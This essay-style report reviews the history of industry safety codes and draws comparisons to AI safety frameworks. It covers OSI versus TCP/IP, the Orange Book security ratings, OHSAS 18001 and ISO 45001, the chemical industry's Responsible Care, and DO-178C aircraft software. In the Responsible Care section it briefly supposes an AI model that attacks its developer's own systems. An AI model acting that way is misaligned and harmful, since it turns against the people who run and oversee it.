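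Subsidy cannot fully explain the outcome either, since OSI had plenty of official support. Landweber (2015) writes in *Untold Internet* that most governments outside the United States opposed the internet and would not fund research on it, and estimates that the contest wasted billions of dollars. Yet as much as a quarter of Crocker's customers were in Europe. American money made the difference because it paid for software that people could run. Landweber, Crocker and Chiappa all took part on the winning side, so their accounts may be kinder to the internet's methods than a neutral history would be.

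Participants also dispute how hostile the two camps were. In Russell's account, internet engineers revolted in 1992 when their leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol as the successor to IP. Crocker, then a member of the IETF's steering group, says the protocol had a reasonable chance and that people were angry with the leaders for choosing it before the evaluation had finished. Lyman (2024), in *OSI and alternate reality*, objects to the term "wars" because some of the same people were working on both sets of protocols.

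### What TCP/IP left out

TCP/IP's simpler design had problems that appeared only after it had displaced OSI. IP addresses are 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them, too few for a worldwide network. The IETF defined IPv6, which has longer addresses, in 1996, but in 2013 it carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic. Another problem, which Mulvenna and Boland pointed out, was that users had trouble finding out whom to contact when something went wrong, because no central authority ran the internet.

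The most serious omission was security. IP does not check that a packet came from its stated source address. Telnet and the original file transfer program sent passwords as readable text, and the mail protocol accepted any sender's name. These were smaller risks on a research network of ARPA contractors than on one open to the public. In February 1994 the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles computer security incidents, warned that intruders listening in on network traffic had captured access details for tens of thousands of systems. In February 2018 attackers sent requests to thousands of servers, forging the address of GitHub, the software-hosting site, as the sender. The replies reached 1.35 terabits per second and knocked GitHub offline for several minutes.

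OSI might not have done better on security. Even in the second version of GOSIP, security was optional and NIST called the section a placeholder. ISO had a security architecture by 1988, but it listed the services a network might need without specifying how to build them. Day points out that OSI did provide a standard place to plug in authentication when two applications connect, which TCP/IP lacked. Some of this work survives in the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which follow X.509, a format from the directory standards developed alongside OSI.

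Engineers have since added much of the missing protection on top of TCP/IP. Netscape released encryption for web connections in 1995, but it took until about 2017 for half of page loads to use it. Forged addresses have been harder to deal with. A network operator can block outgoing packets with a false sender address, and the IETF has recommended this since the late 1990s. But the operator pays for the filtering, which protects targets of attacks on other networks, and some operators still do not do it.

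## Computer security: the Orange Book

In August 1983, the US Defense Department published a code for computer security, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. Government evaluators used it to rate commercial operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls access to its files. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, to A1. The department expected manufacturers to start near the bottom and work their way up, but few got past the lower ratings. An international code replaced the Orange Book around 1999, and in 2014 the US government gave up broad evaluations of operating systems.

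### What each class required

By the late 1960s one computer could serve many people at once, and the armed forces wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machine. The Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified transport service with an occasional secret mission. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of a computer secure enough for such work cost $100 million a year, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Steven Lipner, who wrote the paper, took part in the research that followed and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book.

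The Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems. By the late 1970s it had decided to rate products that manufacturers would sell to everyone. The National Computer Security Center, set up inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, rated them free of charge. In December 1985 the department made the code compulsory for its own technical evaluations of systems that handled classified data (Department of Defense, 1985).

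The table shows what each class added to the one below, based on the summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). The last column totals Lipner's yearly figures and counts some products more than once because manufacturers submitted new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (the product failed to reach C1) | None listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
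| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each person did | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may open it. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces mandatory access control by comparing the label on each file with the clearance of each user. Someone cleared for Secret cannot open a Top Secret file. A program working for a Top Secret user cannot write to a file with a lower label, because it might be a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while copying secrets to where a spy can collect them.

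Data can leak even when a system follows these rules. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) gives the example of an unclassified file that the system locks while anyone is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An accomplice without clearance keeps trying to write to the file and reads each bit from whether the system refuses. Engineers call this a covert channel, and they found they could not remove every such channel from a shared computer. From B2 upwards, manufacturers therefore had to look for covert channels and limit the damage.

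An A1 product also needed a proof, checked with approved software, that its design obeyed the security model. The proof did not cover the code. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that a trained specialist could prove two to six lines of code a day and that probably fewer than 200 people could do the work. The core of SCOMP, a Honeywell system that reached A1, had about 10,000 lines, so proving it at that rate would have taken one specialist roughly 7 to 20 years. The drafters had planned a class A2 for proved code but dropped it before publication.

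### Few buyers for the higher classes

The centre had completed twenty evaluations by the end of 1990, twelve of them at C2. Only two general-purpose operating systems, SCOMP and Multics, had passed at B2 or above. The drafters had expected C2 and B1, which they nicknamed "training wheels", to be a brief introduction to the important work at B2 and above.

The computer maker DEC nearly joined the top class. It began studying an A1 system in 1981 and tested a nearly complete one with customers in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer machines, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. The system also had no support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in an office, and export controls would have made foreign sales difficult. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because too few people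 would buy it.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. Its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3, so the company did no further formal proofs for the next version. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proofs and evaluation made secure products late and expensive, which put buyers off, and low sales raised the price further. Government agencies often asked for high security in their tenders and then waived the requirement.

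The ratings also confused purchasing officers. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the code and was the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* an officer who refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because Multics was the only one, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other customers insisted on A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, which did not exist.

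### Disputes over what the code meant

The first surprise was the rating of RACF, an IBM product that added access controls to the company's mainframe computers. Early drafts of the code had named RACF as a typical candidate for C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1, a rating no other product ever received. Lipner remembers that RACF fell short of C2 because it did not guarantee that a new file would contain no remnants of deleted ones, a check that IBM thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, says the reason was that customers could switch off the record of users' actions. In either case, IBM's decision to keep the product fast lowered its rating.

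The drafters had removed the named examples from later versions, so evaluators had to rely on the wording alone. Evaluators and manufacturers argued on an electronic forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". When the centre asked the drafters what a term meant, the drafters often disagreed with one another.

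The centre treated each ruling like case law to keep evaluations consistent. A ruling could take from weeks to years, and manufacturers could not safely settle a design while they waited. Rulings also tended to add requirements, a tendency people at the centre called "criteria creep". Some companies abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and manufacturers complained that they knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging.

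The Orange Book required little design documentation for classes C2 and B1. By the mid-1980s, however, evaluators insisted on detailed design documents for both because they could not otherwise understand the products. Companies' internal records were often incomplete or out of date, so they hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but their own engineers did not use. AI developers could do the same if regulators judge safety mainly from written reports.

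### "C2 by '92"

With so few products in the higher classes, the government aimed for a lower one. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so agencies could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated. The number of evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline.

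The centre diluted the code when it stopped pushing manufacturers towards the higher classes, although these remained in the text. The centre's treatment of C2 was closer to absorption, because the drafters had modelled that class on access controls that companies already sold. C2 features such as individual logins and file permissions are now standard. Lipner thinks it is an open question whether manufacturers would have added them without the code.

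A C2 rating also covered less than buyers might assume. None of the computers the centre had rated by 1991 included network software in the evaluated version, according to the National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991). Adding the software could void the rating. In 1996 the rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy disk drives disabled. Agencies could meet the policy by buying a rated product, even if they then used it in a way the evaluators had never examined.

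### The Common Criteria and the 2014 decision

The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so European governments wrote their own code. Manufacturers who sold in both America and Europe then had to pay for two evaluations. Governments replaced the American and European codes with a joint one, the Common Criteria, at the end of the 1990s. By 2014, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

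The Orange Book had tied each set of security features to a fixed amount of checking. The Common Criteria separated the two, so a buyer or industry group could write its own list of requirements, called a protection profile, and choose how thoroughly evaluators should check them. The drafters of the Orange Book had rejected a similar idea in the early 1980s because they thought purchasing officers would need a simple scale. Schaefer still thinks they were right and calls the Common Criteria "swollen and confusing". But the fixed classes gave manufacturers no credit for features that did not serve the military's main concern, keeping secrets, and banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records.

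Hardy explained in 2004 that independent laboratories had taken over most of the evaluation work in the United States, with the government checking their results. The companies pay the laboratories, which gives them some reason to be lenient. The early Common Criteria evaluations otherwise resembled the old ones, with long design documents and frequent rulings on what the text meant.

Meanwhile, outside researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. Windows 2000, for example, received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, at the fourth of seven levels. In July 2003 a group of Polish researchers reported a serious flaw in it, and in August the Blaster worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next, used the flaw to infect computers around the world.

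Lipner reports the finding about evaluated products without giving figures. Little can be inferred from it about the Orange Book's higher classes, because there were hardly any such products to attack. But it was a serious problem for the ordinary evaluations, on which companies were spending most of their effort. From about 2005 some member countries questioned whether these evaluations worked, and the members eventually concluded that examining products in detail, with all the design documents this required, brought no benefit.

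In March 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only narrowly specified features. NIAP first issued its list of these features in 2015, and *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a later version. Oracle had its Linux system certified against a version before the 2022 one, together with the lowest of the seven Common Criteria levels.

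### Secure development and patching

In the industry practice that took over, companies build security checks into their own development work, outsiders look for flaws in the finished products, and the companies send out patches to fix them. The National Research Council's committee had recommended something similar in 1991, in which an independent team would review a product's design, and the company would then release the product and fix flaws as users reported them. In the version industry adopted, the company's own staff usually do the review.

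Microsoft changed its methods after a series of worms in 2001. Bill Gates told employees in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 the company made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most products. Lipner created this process and led its team for many years. Before writing code, engineers work out how an attacker might misuse the design. They avoid programming functions that often cause memory errors, scan the code with automatic tools and feed the program malformed data to see if it fails. A security team reviews the product before release. Unlike the documents written for Orange Book evaluators, the analysis of possible attacks helps engineers build the product.

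Some evidence suggests that this helped. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003, the first server version to benefit from the new methods, needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000 had. But such counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws.

Patching protects only people who install the patch. Microsoft released a patch for the Blaster flaw almost four weeks before the worm appeared, but the worm still infected millions of computers. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who study it to find the flaw. Schaefer recalls that in the 1970s, teams hired to break into computers found repaired systems easier to break into the next time, because the repairs introduced new flaws. Automatic updates have since shortened the delay in installing patches, but users and their technical staff still have to clean up any damage done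 before a patch arrives.

### Bad requirements or too few buyers

Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good by drawing researchers and manufacturers into unproductive work on mandatory access control, formal security models and excessive documentation, among other things. Customers did not want these things, and the government was too small a market to make manufacturers change how they built products. In a naval experiment with email, a system based on mandatory access control was almost unusable.

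Lipner's judgement on mandatory access control now looks too harsh. NSA researchers developed SELinux, which adds such controls to the Linux operating system, and since 2014 Google's Android has used it on most of the world's phones to limit what each program can do. The rules on a phone mainly keep programs apart and have little to do with Secret or Top Secret labels. Mandatory access control has proved useful, but without the mathematical proofs that A1 required. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, says that the NSA chose SELinux and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet". Smith had helped build a system to A1 standards and ship it, but the team never completed the evaluation.

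Others put more blame on the market. Buyers cannot see how carefully a company built its product. The National Research Council compared this to two painted picnic tables that look the same, although only one is made of treated wood that will last. Ratings were supposed to reveal the difference, but few customers thought the better product was worth the price and the wait. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* blames high development costs and the small number of users for keeping multilevel security, the military's original aim, out of commercial products. Schaefer complains that the products people bought instead were bloated and easy to break into, and that their users had to keep installing urgent patches.

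The people making these judgements had something at stake. Lipner cancelled an A1 product and then built the best-known alternative, while Schaefer was defending a code he had helped to write. Roger Schell, another of its main authors, later ran companies that sold high-security systems, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012).

Lipner and Schaefer both show that hardly anyone bought products from the higher classes, but they disagree on whether those products would have protected people. A few dozen sales are too few to settle that question. Lipner has the stronger case against the Orange Book as officials ran it, because more buyers would not have fixed its neglect of networks or its slow rulings. Schaefer is more convincing on who paid for its failure, since the patches and worms of the following decades cost users far more than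 they cost software companies.

The government's own behaviour supports the argument about demand. The centre's approved list included Multics, which ran the forum where evaluators and manufacturers argued, but Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office heads, to use any commercial product on the list.

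## Workplace and chemical safety: industry codes and their results

The Orange Book's higher classes failed partly because few buyers wanted them, while workplace safety certificates have sold much better. Firms pay outside auditors to check how they manage risks to their staff, and until 2018 the best-known standard for these audits came from a group made up mostly of certification bodies. The chemical industry also wrote its own code after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In both fields, economists later measured what happened to injuries, accidents or pollution.

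### OHSAS 18001 and the ILO guidelines

A safety management standard lists what managers must do, such as identify hazards, train staff, investigate accidents and correct what went wrong. It does not specify how high a factory's guard rails should be. The firm sets its own targets.

In 1996 BSI, the British national standards body, published BS 8800, guidance on managing workplace health and safety that auditors could not use to certify a firm. BSI later asked ISO for an international standard. ISO's members narrowly rejected the proposal on 19 April 2000, as EHS Today reported in *Will ILO Take the Lead on OSH Management Systems?*

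Certification bodies had already developed a standard without ISO. In 1999, thirteen organisations brought together by BSI's commercial arm published OHSAS 18001. Nine of them certified firms, and no union or employers' federation was listed as a member. There is very little public information on how the group drafted the text, according to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), a report for the US Labor Department.

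The official alternative came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. In 2001 the three sides agreed safety management guidelines, known as ILO-OSH 2001, which covered much the same ground as OHSAS 18001 but put more weight on involving workers. The guidelines were not binding, and the ILO did not want a certification industry to develop around them, so firms declared their own compliance.

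Firms chose the standard that came with a certificate, OHSAS 18001. The group behind it counted 3,898 certificates in 2003, 54,357 in 116 countries by 2009, and 92,302 by 2011. Some of the yearly totals include certificates for similar national standards, so the growth rate is only approximate. About 600 of the certificates in the 2011 total were in the United States.

BSI explained the preference in a letter to ISO included in ISO's *New work item proposal* (2013). Firms could not use guidelines to prove anything to an outsider. A building contractor bidding for work abroad could tell the client it followed the ILO's advice, but could not show a certificate from an independent auditor. A certificate also becomes more useful as more clients recognise it, which gave OHSAS 18001 some of the network effect that safety rules usually lack.

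The outcome runs against Sowa's law, because many firms chose the more demanding route. A firm could follow OHSAS 18001 without a certificate, but getting one meant paying outside auditors, whereas a firm could simply declare that it followed the ILO guidelines. However, OHSAS 18001 reached the market two years before the ILO guidelines, while ISO was still arguing about whether to start work on a standard.

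### The unions and ISO 45001

The ILO thought private bodies should not set standards in this field, and in 2007 its governing body asked ISO to stay out. BSI proposed an ISO standard again in February 2013, arguing that governments could require industries to follow it "in lieu of creating new legislation". The next month ISO's secretary-general, Rob Steele, sent members the proposal along with the ILO's objections and told them that only they could decide. The members approved the project in June, and in August ISO and the ILO agreed that the ILO's standards would prevail in any conflict.

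Unions believed that ISO broke this agreement with its first full draft, in July 2014. Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation, complained that ISO had deleted the word "workers" almost everywhere, made it optional to involve workers' representatives and encouraged managers to blame accidents on staff behaviour. *Brutish Standards* (Burrow, 2014) reports that at most four of the 83 experts in the drafting group came from workers' organisations. It also quotes Hugh Robertson, head of safety at Britain's Trades Union Congress, as saying that the standards bodies wanted a product they could sell. It lists BSI's price for a one-day introductory course on OHSAS 18001 as £490.

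In October 2014, 29 national bodies voted for the draft and 17 against, two votes short of the necessary two-thirds. A later draft also fell short in 2016. PSI (2016), the international federation of public service unions, welcomed the result and noted that the draft still did not require employers to provide protective equipment free of charge or recognise a worker's right to leave a dangerous situation. PSI also objected that private auditors would judge compliance, which it feared would weaken national law and the role of the state.

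ISO published ISO 45001 in March 2018, after five years instead of the planned three. The standard succeeded OHSAS 18001 and drew on the ILO guidelines, and ISO added a section on worker participation that is not in its common template for management standards. The unions had therefore won a real change to the text, but not their main demand, that the ILO write the standard and governments enforce it. In the terms used for AI codes, ISO had absorbed the industry standard without making it binding.

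Employers did not want a binding standard either. In a briefing distributed as USCIB's *Fact Sheet for Business*, the International Organisation of Employers opposed any link between management standards and a firm's licence to operate, and said that consultancies saw certification as a major business opportunity.

In Denmark, the unions' fear of private enforcement had partly come true years earlier. A 2001 law excused certified firms from an initial state inspection that they would otherwise have had to pay for. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*, by Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, reports that in practice certifiers took over the checks unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. In 2005 a revised law gave OHSAS 18001 the same status as the Danish standards.

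### Injuries at certified workplaces

The most favourable evidence on OHSAS 18001 comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records with workplace injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. According to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by LRQA, one of the certifiers, ten certification bodies gave the researchers the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified, just over 1,300 certifications in all. Many of these sites did not appear in the injury figures for the relevant years, and BSI puts the number the researchers could study at roughly 300.

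Each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with a 21 per cent lower chance of certification in the next two years, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022). For each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work, the chance was 36 per cent lower. Certified workplaces were therefore safer on average even before they were audited.

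A plain comparison of certified and uncertified sites would credit the standard with that head start. The researchers therefore estimated from recorded characteristics how likely each site was to seek certification, and matched certified sites to uncertified ones with a similar likelihood, a method called propensity score matching. Then they compared changes over time instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certified factory goes from ten injuries a year to seven while its match goes from ten to nine. Going by the match, injuries would have fallen by one anyway, so the estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year.

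On this basis, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent. Certifiers have used the result in their marketing, and Bureau Veritas claimed that it "eliminates all doubt", but other researchers have reached different results.

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, followed 805 Danish workplaces with certified safety systems and 12,297 similar ones without, from 2010 to 2018. The first group's risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. The study found no improvement in reportable accidents overall.

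Danish firms may have done the useful work while preparing for the audit, as Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge, or the safer firms may have been the ones that applied. Danish firms also had a motive to seek certification that had little to do with injuries, because it spared them a state inspection. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certification was only loosely related to accidents, with signs that firms with worse records were more likely to seek it.

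In a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) found a small group of certified workplaces that reported many formal procedures but few specific measures to prevent injuries. The workplaces reported their own practices, so the true share of such workplaces may be larger.

### Responsible Care

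In December 1984 a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry as well as the company, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

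*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The program had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes told companies what activities to carry out but set no level of performance. For example, a company had to reduce its waste but decided by how much, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. AI companies' frontier safety frameworks leave them a similar choice.

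Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. One CMA board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than before, and that this spillover shrank once the code began. The code may have reduced the spillover by making the industry safer or by making critics less suspicious.

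### Effects on pollution

King and Lenox tested the code using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were CMA members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

To compare a paint factory with a fertiliser plant, they weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they calculated the expected emissions of a plant with a given number of employees. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as dirty for its type.

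Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other firms. They also polluted more than similar firms and were more likely to be in heavily polluting branches of the industry. Large, well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and heavy polluters would benefit most from looking like other firms.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models members improved more slowly. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have protected members from scrutiny by making it harder to tell good companies from bad, and shifted critics' attention to non-members.

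The finding of slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter model that compares each firm with itself over time. That model's estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the code's effect from the reasons for joining it, they needed something that pushed a company to join without affecting the plant under study. They use the chemical company Dow as an example. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant also comes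 under the code. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there after Dow joins can be attributed to the code. The method fails if plants share clean technology, because work in New Jersey would then make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, compared with an average fall of 4 per cent a year across all plants. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. In their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants, the average effect was usually close to zero, and pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the calculation. No version showed that the code reduced pollution on average.

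### Effects on accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using regulatory pressure over pollution to separate the code's effect from the decision to join. Plants had to report work accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). Membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. That implies roughly 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the code and 1.3 with it.

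Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records, so it would understate the code's effect if companies joined because they knew of unrecorded dangers. The larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affected accidents only by leading companies to join. That may not hold, since a manager who replaces leaking valves to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent an explosion. Even the smaller estimate implies a saving of $180 million a year.

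The difference between accidents and pollution probably has to do with who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its own workers and stops production, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even without an inspector. Routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby, so a company gains little from reducing emissions unless a regulator or the public notices.

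AI developers face both kinds of harm. A model that attacks its developer's own systems harms the company directly, and a shared code could help in that case even with weak enforcement. If a customer uses the model to plan a biological attack, the victims are mostly outsiders.

### Adding outside auditors

The critics had some effect on the industry. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Outside certification of members' management systems became compulsory in 2005. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

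Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether the audits reduced accidents. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other plants, using data from 1996 to 2010 on 1,136 chemical plants owned by 566 member and non-member firms. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

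One possible explanation is that the code had already prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect over five years. But the auditors were certifying management systems, and a plant with an orderly one can still be dangerous.

### Audits, sanctions and who joins

King and Lenox concluded that industry codes need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. A comparison of OHSAS 18001 in the United States with the early Responsible Care supports this conclusion. OHSAS 18001 had auditors inspect workplaces and attracted the better performers, while the early Responsible Care had no inspections and did not attract them. The wider set of results fits the conclusion less well.

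| Study | Code and outcome | Outside audit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001, US injuries and illnesses | Yes | 20% fewer |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | Certified systems, severe accidents in Denmark | Yes | No further fall after certification |
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care, toxic emissions to 1996 | No | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
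| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care, toxic emissions to 2001 | No | 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Responsible Care, accidents to 2001 | No | 69.3% fewer, or 0.66 fewer per 100 plants |
| Li and colleagues | Responsible Care, accidents to 2010 | Added in 2005 | No significant change from the audit |

The largest estimated benefit came from a code without auditors, and two studies of audited schemes found no measurable gain. An audit helps when it examines something that matters for safety and failing it has consequences for the company. OHSAS auditors examined procedures and were paid by the firm they audited. They could suspend or withdraw a certificate, and accreditation bodies checked that the auditors were competent and independent, according to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021). But a firm that lost its certificate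 could keep operating. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could be just as limited if the auditors checked only whether a company had followed its own framework.

American nuclear power is the usual example of an industry code backed by real sanctions. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected their plants. Twice it passed its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Cooperation was easier because there were few companies and regulation limited competition between them. Rees's judgement rests on a detailed history without a comparison group, because every nuclear operator was subject to the same scheme.

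The meaning of the estimates also depends on which firms joined. Safer workplaces in the United States sought OHSAS 18001 certificates, while dirtier firms joined Responsible Care. A buyer could therefore treat an OHSAS 18001 certificate as a sign of a safe supplier, even if certification had done nothing to improve safety, but could not treat Responsible Care membership as a sign of a clean one.

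Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. Suppose a factory appoints a new manager who cares about safety, and who repairs the machines and applies for a certificate in the same year. The comparison site has the same size, industry and injury record, but no new manager. Injuries fall at the factory and researchers credit the certificate, although the repairs would have happened without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's approach can deal with this problem only if their assumption about plants in different states is true, and they can test that only in part.

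Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the kind of firm that volunteers, so a government could not use it to predict what would happen if it forced reluctant firms to adopt the same code. Those firms might gain more, since they have more to fix, or they might produce the documents and change nothing. None of these researchers compared a private code with a binding public one. The 20 per cent reduction at American workplaces is relative to uncertified sites subject to the same safety laws, so it measures what the standard added to the law. It does not show how well the standard would work in place of the law, as BSI offered governments in 2013 and the unions feared.

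Random selection would avoid these problems, and researchers have used it to study government inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied a period when California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection by lottery. Injuries at the inspected sites fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar sites that were not selected. The effect is smaller than the one reported for OHSAS 18001, but the evidence is much stronger because companies did not choose whether to take part.

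Even the weaker methods would be hard to apply to AI codes. Too few companies have safety frameworks for researchers to build a matched comparison group. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because Congress had required thousands of factories to report their emissions to a public register, whether or not they had signed the industry's code. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

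## Aircraft software: a detailed code that kept its place

An airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft whose design no aviation authority has approved, whereas a factory that loses its safety certificate can keep operating. The approval covers the software on board, and manufacturers nearly always obtain it by following a code called DO-178. RTCA, a standards body in Washington, first published the code in 1981 and issued the current version, DO-178C, in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text under another number. No simpler alternative has displaced the code in 45 years, including one that American regulators sponsored.

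### Five levels of checking

Airliner designers must show that any failure that would prevent a safe landing is likely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a program for that long, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore deals mainly with how a team plans, writes and checks its software.

Before that work starts, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if each system failed. The worst outcome that the software could contribute to determines its level, and the level determines how many objectives the team must meet. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

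| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to a safe landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: much smaller safety margins, perhaps a few deaths | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

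An objective is a result the team must demonstrate, for example that every requirement has a test or that every piece of the program traces back to a requirement. An independent check is done by someone other than the author. The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, from 26 to 62. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more of its objectives need an independent check. Passenger entertainment falls under level E, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), so the code sets no objectives for it.

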